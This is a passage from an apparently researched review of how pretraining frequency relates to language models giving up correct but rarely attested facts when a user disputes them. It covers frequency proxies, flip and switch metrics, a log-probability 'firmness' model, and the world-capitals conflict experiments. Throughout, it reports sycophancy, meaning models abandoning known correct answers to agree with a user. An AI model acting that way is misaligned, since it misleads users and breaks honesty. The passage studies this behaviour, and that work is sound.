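# Pretraining frequency and whether language models give up rarely attested facts under user pressure

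## How fact frequency, model knowledge and answer changes are measured

A large language model learns to predict text, and in training it stores many facts, such as who directed a film or where a poet was born. It answers questions about well-known subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. Chat models also tend to drop an answer, sometimes a correct one, when a user disputes it. If the two tendencies are connected, the link is how well a model holds on to facts that its training text repeated often, compared with facts that the text barely mentioned.

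*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses the director of *The Dark Knight*, Christopher Nolan, as an example of a fact that every model should know, and the director of *Supercock*, Gus Trikonis, as an example of one that is easy to miss. A model may name both directors correctly but, when a user insists in each conversation that the director was David Nutter, keep Nolan and give up Trikonis. It may have held the obscure fact less firmly, or it may never have known the fact and guessed correctly by luck, in which case the user didn't override any knowledge. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know how often the fact appeared in the training text, whether the model knew it, and exactly what happened to its answer after the user objected.

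### Counting how often a fact appears

The pretraining corpus is the text on which a developer first trains a model, before tuning it to behave as an assistant. Facts in it are hard to count because the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) instead counted entities, which are named people, places, works or things. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and this number is the fact's document frequency.

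Counting the documents that mention both names is a rough measure. When the team read 300 of the matching documents, a third had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had something relevant, and the remaining 40% mentioned both names but had nothing relevant. Counting only one of the two names takes less computation but is a worse measure. Among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, single-name counts no longer correlate with a model's accuracy.

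The method also requires access to the pretraining corpus. Kandpal and colleagues took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a 128-core machine. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's corpus, so for that model they could only scale up counts from a public collection of web pages. This substitution has some justification, because the rank correlations between document frequencies in the five corpora they processed ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of facts.

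Most later work on closed models uses a proxy for how often a fact appears in the pretraining data. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured an entity's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, because views are very easy to look up and nobody outside the developer can count how often an entity appears in a private corpus. Their dataset, PopQA, contains about 14,000 questions of 16 types (director, author, occupation and so on), each with the page views of its subject. In the 450 PopQA questions that Jeripity Venkata used, the subjects' page views ranged from 27 to 492,490 a month.

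Page views measure what readers look up, which only loosely matches what a corpus contains. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.34 between page views and how often the same names occur in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Another common proxy is the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a similarly weak correlation of 0.29 between this number and counts in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts page views only up to the end of 2024, the cutoff of the corpus it studies, because later surges of interest, such as the one in Greenland, could not have influenced the model.

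Page views also count interest in the subject of a question, whereas document frequency counts documents that mention both the subject and the answer. This matters for the film questions. A question about a minor crew member of *The Dark Knight* would count as popular although very few documents name that person. All this noise will usually make any relation look weaker than it is. A weak link between page views and resistance to contradiction is therefore poor evidence that frequency does not matter, and a clear link is stronger evidence than it appears to be.

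A long-tail fact appears in few pretraining documents. Most facts are long-tail because most entities are obscure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) mirrors this by grouping entities by their number of Wikidata statements and making the groups exponentially larger as popularity falls. Ordinary quiz datasets favor more common facts. Most questions in TriviaQA, one of the two datasets Kandpal and colleagues used, concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so results from testing user pressure on these questions may not apply well to obscure films like *Supercock*.

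### Four kinds of contradiction

Researchers have contradicted models in at least four ways, which differ too much for a result from one to substitute for a result from another.

A user's claim can be introduced before the model has answered. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) puts each question to a model alone, then repeats it in a fresh prompt with an added line such as "I think the answer is X." The fresh prompt contains no earlier answer for the model to defend, so a change of answer is a difference between two separate runs. The wording of the claim still matters considerably. When the line began with "We think" and asked what "we" think, wrong claims lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the next most damaging phrasing lowered it by 16.

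A bare challenge questions the model's answer without proposing another. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) made this format well known with its FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered classification questions in seven tasks, and a simulated user then asked something like "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Those models are long out of date, but two details remain relevant. All ten changed wrong answers more readily than right ones; GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. "Are you sure?" alone produced changes in 27% of conversations, compared with 57% when the user first said "I don't think so".

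The user can also name a wrong alternative after the model has answered, as in the David Nutter example. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of naming an answer by auditing SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before and after the model answers. In SycEval's milder versions, only the early objection named a target answer, so the comparison mixed the effect of timing with the effect of naming. With the missing condition added, naming a target raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 points, depending on the model and the test. When both objections named a target, models gave way less to the early one in three of five comparisons, the reverse of SycEval's published result. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the effect of timing varied among them. In multiple choice, Qwen3-4B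 gave way more to the early objection, by 20 points.

Finally, the contradiction can come from a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models the same assertions, attributed sometimes to the user and sometimes to a document. Models gave more weight to the document in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. When a model had been right on its own and the assertion was wrong, it kept its answer 41% of the time if the assertion came from a user and 31% if it came from a document. The questions tested common sense and arithmetic, so these percentages may not apply to facts about entities.

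Some designs combine features of these categories. In the main test by Jeripity Venkata, the model answers, and the next message reads "New source disagrees", gives a false name for the director and repeats the question. The message offers an alternative after the answer, as a stubborn user would, but it cites a source and applies no social pressure.

User pressure means a message in which the user disputes the model's answer or asserts another one, with or without a reason. Sycophancy here means giving way to the user's view when the model's own knowledge supports a different answer, though the field has no settled definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the term also used for flattery, softened criticism and emotional reassurance. Most of the papers (44) studied models giving up correct, checkable answers.

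### Switches, flips and known items

A switch is any change from the model's first answer to the one the user suggests, whether or not the first answer was correct. If the user only asks "Are you sure?" and suggests no answer, researchers count any change as a switch. A flip is a switch away from a correct answer. For example, a model that first names the wrong director of *Supercock* and then accepts the user's suggestion of David Nutter has switched but not flipped.

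Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, sorted trials into the four resulting cells. They asked multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged the answers without naming an alternative, using prompts such as "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." The table gives each cell's share of all trials for two models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

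| First answer | Kept under pressure | Changed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Held: GPT-5.4 mini 60.5%, Llama 3.1 8B 24.5% | Flip: GPT-5.4 mini 16.5%, Llama 3.1 8B 23.4% |
| Wrong | Error kept: GPT-5.4 mini 8.3%, Llama 3.1 8B 11.0% | Change without a flip: GPT-5.4 mini 14.7%, Llama 3.1 8B 41.2% |

Llama changed its answer in 65% of trials, but flips from a right answer to a wrong one made up only 23% of trials. As a share of the trials in which Llama was right at first, those flips come to 49%. These three rates measure different things, so a comparison between studies has to begin by checking which denominator each study uses.

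The bottom right cell also needs careful reading, because some of the changes it counts may have been corrections. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the SycEval procedure and calls a change from right to wrong regressive and a change from wrong to right progressive. Seo and colleagues also vary whether the user is right. Averaged over their models and topics, wrong claims from the user changed 20% of correct answers to wrong ones, while correct claims led the models to correct 53% of their wrong answers. A single rate of agreement with the user would count both kinds of change together.

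A correct first answer does not prove that a model knows a fact. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and its lucky guesses are counted in the top row of the table with the facts it does know. Studies therefore define a known item as a question on which the model passes a stated test of knowledge. Pokharel and Agrawal require only one correct multiple-choice answer. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) requires the model to pass two tests. Without pressure, it must give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. It must also produce the correct answer at least once in 20 attempts without options to choose from. The second threshold is lenient, but half the retained items had at least 19 correct answers. Overridden knowledge, the quantity of interest, consists of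 the known items that a model gives up under pressure, so its size depends on which test defines "known".

### When pressure is enough to flip an answer

A model does not simply hold one answer. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and De Marez and colleagues use this to treat a flip as the crossing of a threshold. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before any pressure, measured as a difference of logarithms:

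firmness = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

The push is the amount by which the pressure reduces that lead. A flip requires a push at least as large as the firmness. The two answers tie when the push equals the firmness, and the suggested answer moves ahead when the push is larger.

Suppose a model gives Nolan a probability of 0.90 and the user's candidate 0.05. The firmness is ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18, or about 2.89. For *Supercock* it gives Trikonis 0.50 and the user's candidate 0.40, and the firmness is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Choosing the likelier name each time, the model answers both questions correctly, and an accuracy test sees no difference between them. Under pressure they come apart, at least for some pushes:

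| Push | Lead left to Nolan (0.90 against 0.05) | Lead left to Trikonis (0.50 against 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.79, kept | 0.12, kept |
| 1.0 | 1.89, kept | −0.78, flipped |
| 3.0 | −0.11, flipped | −2.78, flipped |

Only a challenge of intermediate strength flips the weaker answer but not the firmer one, because a mild challenge flips neither and a very strong one flips both. An experiment can therefore miss a difference between famous and obscure facts if its pressure is too weak or too strong. The table also assumes that the same words put equal pressure on both facts, and only measurement can show whether they do.

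The first question is whether, among facts that a model gets right, flips become rarer as document frequency rises. Seo and colleagues offer a hint, though their evidence concerns difficulty rather than frequency. Wrong claims overturned 11% of correct answers to geography questions that three reference models had all answered correctly, and 43% of correct answers to those that all three had missed. The second question concerns everything outside the top row of the four-cell table. It is how often models that change their answers about obscure films to David Nutter knew the director in the first place.

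## Accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention a fact

A model can give up a fact under user pressure only if it knows the fact in the first place. In 2022, two teams independently found that whether a model knows a fact depends heavily on how often its training text covers that fact. Both teams asked each question once and marked the answer without contradicting the model, so their results don't measure how well models hold to what they know when a user disagrees.

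### Retraining a model without the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues used DBpedia Spotlight, a program that matches names in text to entries in a public database, to record which entities each document in five corpora mentioned. They then ran it on each quiz question joined to all its accepted answers. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity, and the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it as the question entity. Choosing the question entity this way raises the counts slightly. They dropped every question for which no document contained both entities, because a count of zero usually meant a matching error. Their curve therefore starts at one document and leaves out facts that are truly missing from the corpus.

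They put the questions to two families of open models, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion). On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% for facts with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% for facts with about 10,000, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy also rose with model size, and on facts with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was right over four times as often as the smallest.

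Two checks on another dataset, Natural Questions, suggest that the curve does not arise simply because questions about obscure subjects are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models that received the right paragraph along with the question.

The team ran a stronger test by changing the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4 in all), and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that used to have many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that used to have few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

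The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the deleted documents contained a lot of other information about the same people and places. Still, a drop concentrated on the well-documented questions is hard to explain unless the documents taught the model the answers. The experiment compares training on all of a fact's documents with training on none of them, so it doesn't show how much each additional document adds. *NanoKnow* (2026) provides some evidence on this from nanochat, a small model with an open corpus. Nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more verified documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5.

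### Popularity, question types and model size

The other 2022 study, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (*The Dark Knight*, director, Christopher Nolan). The team sampled triples, put each subject into a fixed template ("Who was the director of ...?") and accepted any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. Because a uniform sample would have contained very few famous subjects, the team made triples more likely to be included if the subject's names appeared often in a sample of C4. They stopped sampling a relation once it had 2,000 triples. Famous subjects are much more common in PopQA than among facts in general, so an average over PopQA does not represent the full range of questions people might ask.

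The team tested ten models. The best, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. The correlation also depended on which relation the question asked about. Accuracy rose steeply with popularity for questions about directors, but was high for questions about countries regardless of popularity.

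Guessing probably explains the difference. A name often suggests a country, and models asked for a color tended to answer "red". When the team asked what country Pierre is in, GPT-3 answered France, but the question was about the capital of South Dakota. A correct answer to a country question is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than correctly naming the director of an obscure film, which is hard to guess. If a study of user pressure mixes the two kinds of question, some of the answers it counts as knowledge the model gave up will have been guesses.

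Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on subjects with more than about 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose more steadily with size, even on facts mentioned in fewer than 100 documents, but slowly. Extrapolating far beyond any model they tested, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy.

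A later study suggests why size might help so unevenly. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of them against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance in quality. The slope of the curve at quality q is proportional to q(1 − q), so the same increase in size helps about a third as much when q is 0.1 (where the product is 0.09) as when q is 0.5 (where it is 0.25). If facts about films follow a similar curve, the least popular PopQA questions were on its flat lower end for 2022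 models. The fit is only suggestive for individual facts, because S counts works on a whole topic, and additional works often add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

A fact's obscurity also affects how often a model answers at all. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 18,171 questions about entities in three popularity groups. The head consists of the most popular entities, which together account for a third of all popularity. The torso accounts for the next third and the tail for the rest. More than 99.9% of the titles in the film database IMDb are in the tail. GPT-4 answered 40% of head questions, 33% of torso questions and 19% of tail questions correctly.

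The models could also answer "unsure". GPT-4 gave no answer to 36% of head questions and 65% of tail questions, so its share of wrong answers fell from 23% in the head to 16% in the tail. Llama 2 70B abstained about equally often in both groups, and its share of wrong answers rose from 30% to 39%. A test of whether models give up their answers under user pressure can include only questions they answered, so the obscure facts tested would be a more selected group for GPT-4 than for Llama.

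### What newer models know

Models from 2025 and 2026 answer far more of these questions, but they still do worse on obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions divided into seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 scored 83% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 81%. The leading models answered nearly every question in the two easiest tiers correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 67% in the sixth tier, but the best models scored only 22% to 28% in the seventh and hardest, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

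Accuracy declines from tier to tier partly because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them. Better evidence comes from 345 questions about computer scientists, whose citation counts don't depend on any model. On average, 7% of models recognized a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognized one with 10,000 or more.

Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to overall accuracy, but a later release date added almost nothing at a given size. So a small model from 2026 probably has much the same trouble with obscure facts as a small model from 2023, even if it reasons much better.

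Scores can also fall because a model becomes more cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 74%. Li attributes the drop mostly to more frequent refusals, which scored zero, just as wrong answers did.

The effect of popularity differs between models. *Beyond Questions* measures recall, the share of reference facts that a model produces. GPT-5.4's recall was 0.34 for entities of low and middle popularity and 0.47 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09 in all three groups. Scout produces few facts even about famous entities, so it would be hard to use a model like it to test whether popularity makes models less likely to give up facts under user pressure.

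### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

A model may answer wrongly because it does not store the fact, or because it stores the fact but fails to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) separated these cases for 2,150 Wikipedia facts and 13 models. To test storage, they gave each model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, cut off just before the answer. The model either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task.

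Their test of knowledge was stricter and did not include the passage. The model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half of the time. Two questions were in the original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two were in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But frontier models failed the knowledge test on about a quarter to a third of all facts when they had to answer without first generating intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). The table combines the published rates for Gemini-3-Pro to compare facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth.

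| Gemini-3-Pro, answering without thinking | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored and recalled | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Stored but not recalled | 15.3% | 34.7% |
| Not stored | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Among the less viewed facts, those that the model stored but could not recall outnumber the missing ones by about six to one. The exact ratio depends on the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success in a helpful context but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The passage, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model guess, although the team tried to exclude guessable facts. The popularity gap is more reliable than the ratio because both columns use the same definitions.

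Wikipedia is also a favorable source for testing models on obscure facts, because developers probably include it in most training corpora and even its least viewed pages describe subjects that somebody thought worth an article. By contrast, Li's hardest tier includes researchers with 10 to 50 citations, and many facts about them may be absent. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model stored but had not recalled, and at most 20% of those it did not store. In Li's tests, thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all in the hardest tier, as one would expect if the models had never stored most of those answers.

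Later training and the way a model chooses words may make stored facts harder to retrieve. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), tuning a model to be helpful and safe can teach it to hedge on obscure questions, and common methods of choosing the next word discard unlikely candidates, sometimes including the correct rare name.

This distinction matters for user pressure because a user can make a model abandon a correct name only if the model has stored it, even if the model has difficulty recalling it. Otherwise, the user is only replacing a guess.

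A standard test can also miss facts that a model has stored. If a model has stored Gus Trikonis as the director of *Supercock* but first names someone else, and later changes its answer to David Nutter, the change counts as a switch, not a flip. Multiple-choice questions would catch some of these cases. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but no more trouble picking the correct answers from a list.

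Facts that a model recalls only some of the time are probably the most likely to flip under pressure. A model that gives the right answer in five of eight attempts passes the majority threshold. If it gives the same rival answer in the other three, the firmness of the right answer against that rival is ln(5/3), or about 0.51. A push of 1.0 would flip this answer but not the Nolan answer in the earlier example, which has a firmness of 2.89. If rare facts are more often recalled inconsistently, they should flip more easily even when the model stores them as surely as famous ones. None of the studies in this section tested this by applying pressure.

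### Where document counts and page views go wrong

Document counts and page views are both proxies for how often the training text states a fact in a form a model can learn from. Document counts are the closer proxy, but they can be wrong when something goes by several names or shares its name with something else. An article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name misses these mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also returns pages about the city.

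In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled every entity in English Wikipedia, including those referred to by phrases like "the team", and then trained small models on the labeled text. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved by label were about the right entity, compared with as few as 27% of those they found by searching for names. The models learned facts better from text that names the entities, so a perfect count of mentions would have to give "the team" less weight than "the Buffalo Bills".

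One entity can also have common and rare names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often an entity is mentioned under any of its names and, separately, how often each name is mentioned. Its 2,112 facts gave 4,284 combinations of fact and name. A fact can therefore be frequent in the corpus even when the name a user chooses is rare.

A document can also mention both entities without stating the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked documents by hand, two thirds did not contain enough information to answer the question. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) instead looks for both entities within a single sentence. It counts any sentence that names both the Boeing 747 and Boeing, for example, as a statement of who makes the plane. This should remove many accidental pairings, but a sentence about an airline suing Boeing over its 747s would still count.

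Page views avoid some of these problems because each Wikipedia page covers one subject. The questions can still be ambiguous. For example, PopQA includes questions about who directed *Black* and what genre *Unknown* is, and a model may answer wrongly because the question does not specify the work. The sampling method probably made such cases more common, since a title that is also an ordinary word appears very often in C4.

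Page views also give every fact about a subject the same score. Li compared questions about the names of institutions and places with questions about when they were founded or opened. For moderately prominent entities, with articles in 6 to 15 language editions of Wikipedia, an average of 61% of models answered the name questions correctly and 53% answered the year questions correctly. For the most prominent entities, the figures were 73% and 47%. Accuracy rose with prominence for names but not for years, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge omit the year it opened. The most prominent group had only 39 questions, so the small drop for years may be due to chance.

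Even so, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly across 78 of Li's questions. This is much higher than the 0.4 for GPT-3 on PopQA, partly because an average over many models is less noisy than one model's right or wrong answer.

How closely page views track the number of times a subject appears in the training corpus depends on which subjects a study compares. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* counts names in the full training data of the open OLMo models, 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), after filtering out ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States. The rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.76 over all 2,000 entities, but 0.41 among the most frequent and 0.10 among the rarest. The overall figure is inflated because the study kept only the 200 rarest and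 the 200 most frequent of the 5,000 entities it sampled for each type.

*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even higher correlation of 0.81 for 525 concepts, but its examples give reason for caution. One of its three least popular concepts is "Dark Souls (video game)", with 49 mentions in the corpus and a popularity score of 27, although the game is very famous. Both numbers are probably low because hardly anyone writes or looks up the title with the words in parentheses. Using a rarely used form of a name lowers both measures at once and makes them seem to agree.

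Using page views to estimate corpus frequency is a particular problem for the film questions in PopQA. In the art category of the OLMo study, the correlation between page views and corpus counts was only 0.14 among the rarest entities and 0.16 among the most frequent. Page views can distinguish a famous film such as *The Dark Knight* from an obscure one such as *Supercock*, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure films appears more often in a model's training data.

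## World capitals: when a model keeps its remembered answer

Capitals allow a direct test of whether models keep frequent facts better than rare ones. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, opened each prompt with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They combined 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They counted a reply containing "Warsaw" as the remembered answer and one containing "London" as the false one. The false statement comes before the model has answered, and no user disputes anything, so the experiment tests whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt, without any social pressure.

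### The frequency of the country

The main models were from the Pythia family, whose pretraining corpus, the Pile, is public. Yu and colleagues searched its 210 million documents for each country, each capital and each pair of the two, and sorted the prompts into tenths by these counts. Pythia 1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, gave the remembered answer to 43% of all prompts and the false one to 26%. Most of its other replies just repeated the name of the country.

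The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often models gave its real capital. This pattern was clearer in larger models. As model size increased, remembered answers became common first for the countries mentioned most often and then for those mentioned less.

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment on 31 models with the same wording, using 218 countries and 47,299 prompts. The table shows how often each Pythia model gave the remembered answer. The tenths here group countries by how common their names are in general text, and the last column is the rank correlation between name frequency and the share of remembered answers.

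| Pythia model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth | Average of all tenths | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5.3% | 1.9% | 3% | 0.27 |
| 410M | 3.5% | 18.0% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 1B | 6.0% | 30.4% | 15% | 0.51 |
| 1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 39% | 0.57 |
| 2.8B | 18.2% | 80.2% | 64% | 0.51 |
| 6.9B | 10.4% | 65.3% | 34% | 0.60 |
| 12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 44% | 0.63 |

In models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, the gap between the rarest and most common countries is 55 to 64 points. Yu and colleagues also concluded that larger models keep more of their remembered answers, but their largest Pythia model had 2.8 billion parameters, and the two larger models in the re-test kept fewer.

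Rarely mentioned countries could have low rates because the models never learned their capitals. Neither team removed such countries, but the re-test also measured recall without a false statement, and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of the capitals.

Missing knowledge can explain only part of the difference between rare and common countries. Pythia 1.4B gave the remembered answer to 16.5% of prompts about the rarest 40% of countries and 59% of prompts about the most common 40%. Even if all the capitals it didn't know belonged to the rarest group, it would have given the remembered answer for only about 26% of the capitals it knew in that group. So at least 32 points of the 42-point difference remain among capitals that the model could name when nothing contradicted it.

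### Where the pattern disappears

Fouilhé and colleagues counted a model as following the pattern if its rank correlation was at least 0.3 and its share of remembered answers was at least 5 points higher in the most common tenth than in the rarest. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, including six of the seven Pythia models, the two largest GPT-2 models and most of the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

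Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the re-test, showed no such pattern. Its correlation was 0.07, and it kept 11% of its answers for the rarest countries and 9% for the most common. Qwen3-14B kept less than 3% in every tenth. Both models followed the false statement so often that their results could differ little between countries, as in the example where a push of 3.0 flipped both the Nolan and Trikonis answers.

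The opposite problem affects Ministral-3 Instruct 14B, a model from the French company Mistral. It kept 63% of its answers about the rarest tenth of countries and 80% to 99% in each of the other nine tenths. Its rate was 31 percentage points higher for the most common countries than for the rarest, but its correlation was slightly negative because the other nine tenths followed no consistent order.

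Qwen3-Base-14B, which has not been tuned to behave as an assistant, is harder to explain away. It kept between 21% and 32% of its answers in every tenth, far from both extremes, and showed no trend. The smaller base models help to show what changed:

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |

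Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare countries firmly. Alibaba reports training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Firmer storage could explain why the rate for rare countries rises with size, but it does not explain why the rate for common countries falls by 42 points.

They also suggest that the frequency measure is at fault. They used wordfreq, a software package that estimates how common a word is in a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and news, instead of counting how often each country appears in a pretraining corpus. This let them treat models with public and private corpora alike. But word frequency does not distinguish the country of Georgia from the US state, or Jordan from people named Jordan, and it does not measure how often a country appears together with its capital.

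Such errors usually weaken a correlation, so they may have kept some models below the 0.3 threshold. But they don't explain Qwen3-Base-14B's result well, because the same word frequencies gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.72 for the four smaller Qwen3-Base models, which presumably learned from much the same text. If the measure works for those models, it should not fail completely for the 14B model. Counts from Alibaba's corpus would resolve the question, but the corpus is private.

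The wording of the prompt matters more than any of this. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of prompts for which Qwen3-32B preferred the remembered capital rose from 2% to 95%. When they stated the false capital twice before the original question, every Pythia model preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. The original wording happens to put moderate pressure on the larger Pythia models, so differences between countries can appear. The team reported the effect of country frequency only for this wording, so the absence of the pattern in Qwen3-32B may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

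They also gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that marks a user's message, and read only the first ten tokens of each reply. The result for Qwen3-32B is therefore weak evidence about how the model would respond in a chat.

### The frequency of the wrong answer

Yu and colleagues also found that models repeated a false capital less often when its name was common in the Pile. For example, models were more likely to give the real capital when the prompt falsely named Beijing than when it falsely named Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This held whether the country in the question was common or rare.

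This direction is surprising because a common name is usually a more likely continuation even before the false statement appears. That reduces the firmness of the right answer against it and should make the false name easier to adopt. Since the opposite happened, statements with well-known cities probably exert a weaker push, possibly because a city is normally the capital of only one country. A model that has learned to connect Beijing with China has evidence against a sentence that places Beijing in Poland. It has much less evidence against the same claim about Palikir if it barely knows that city.

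An older experiment with documents found the reverse on some of its data. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained the model T5 to answer questions from a passage. They kept the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917.

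For questions about people, the researchers sorted possible substitutes into five groups by Wikipedia page views and tried one from each. T5 adopted popular substitutes more often than obscure ones when the original answer occurred in the training set, whether or not the question did. When the original answer did not occur there, the substitute's popularity made little consistent difference.

The last result may again reflect a lack of room. Longpre and colleagues measured how often the model reverted to the original answer with a memorization ratio:

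memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

This ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions with familiar answers, but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. When a model almost never reverts to the original answer, a more popular substitute can hardly reduce reversions further. The test for inclusion was also weak, because T5 could have taken the correct answer from the passage without remembering it.

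The two experiments need not contradict each other. A famous person can be the answer to many questions, so fame alone does not count against a substitute the way Beijing's link to China does. T5 had also learned to take its answers from passages, unlike the Pythia models. Both results show that a comparison between famous and obscure facts must also control the wrong answer. Using David Nutter as the false director of both *The Dark Knight* and *Supercock* does this. Choosing a false director as famous as the real one would change the frequencies of the right and wrong answers at once.

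### Setting the number of repetitions in training

Countries that appear often in the Pile differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency, so the capitals experiment cannot establish that frequency causes the resistance. To establish that, researchers have to control what the training text contains. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding or removing documents about a fact generally changes whether a model learns it, though not always. The study provides evidence about recall but does not test whether the model keeps the fact when something contradicts it.

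Kim, Kim and colleagues did test this in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. Every training document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. To contradict a model, they showed it a document, a biography with altered details, and asked it to complete a sentence about the person.

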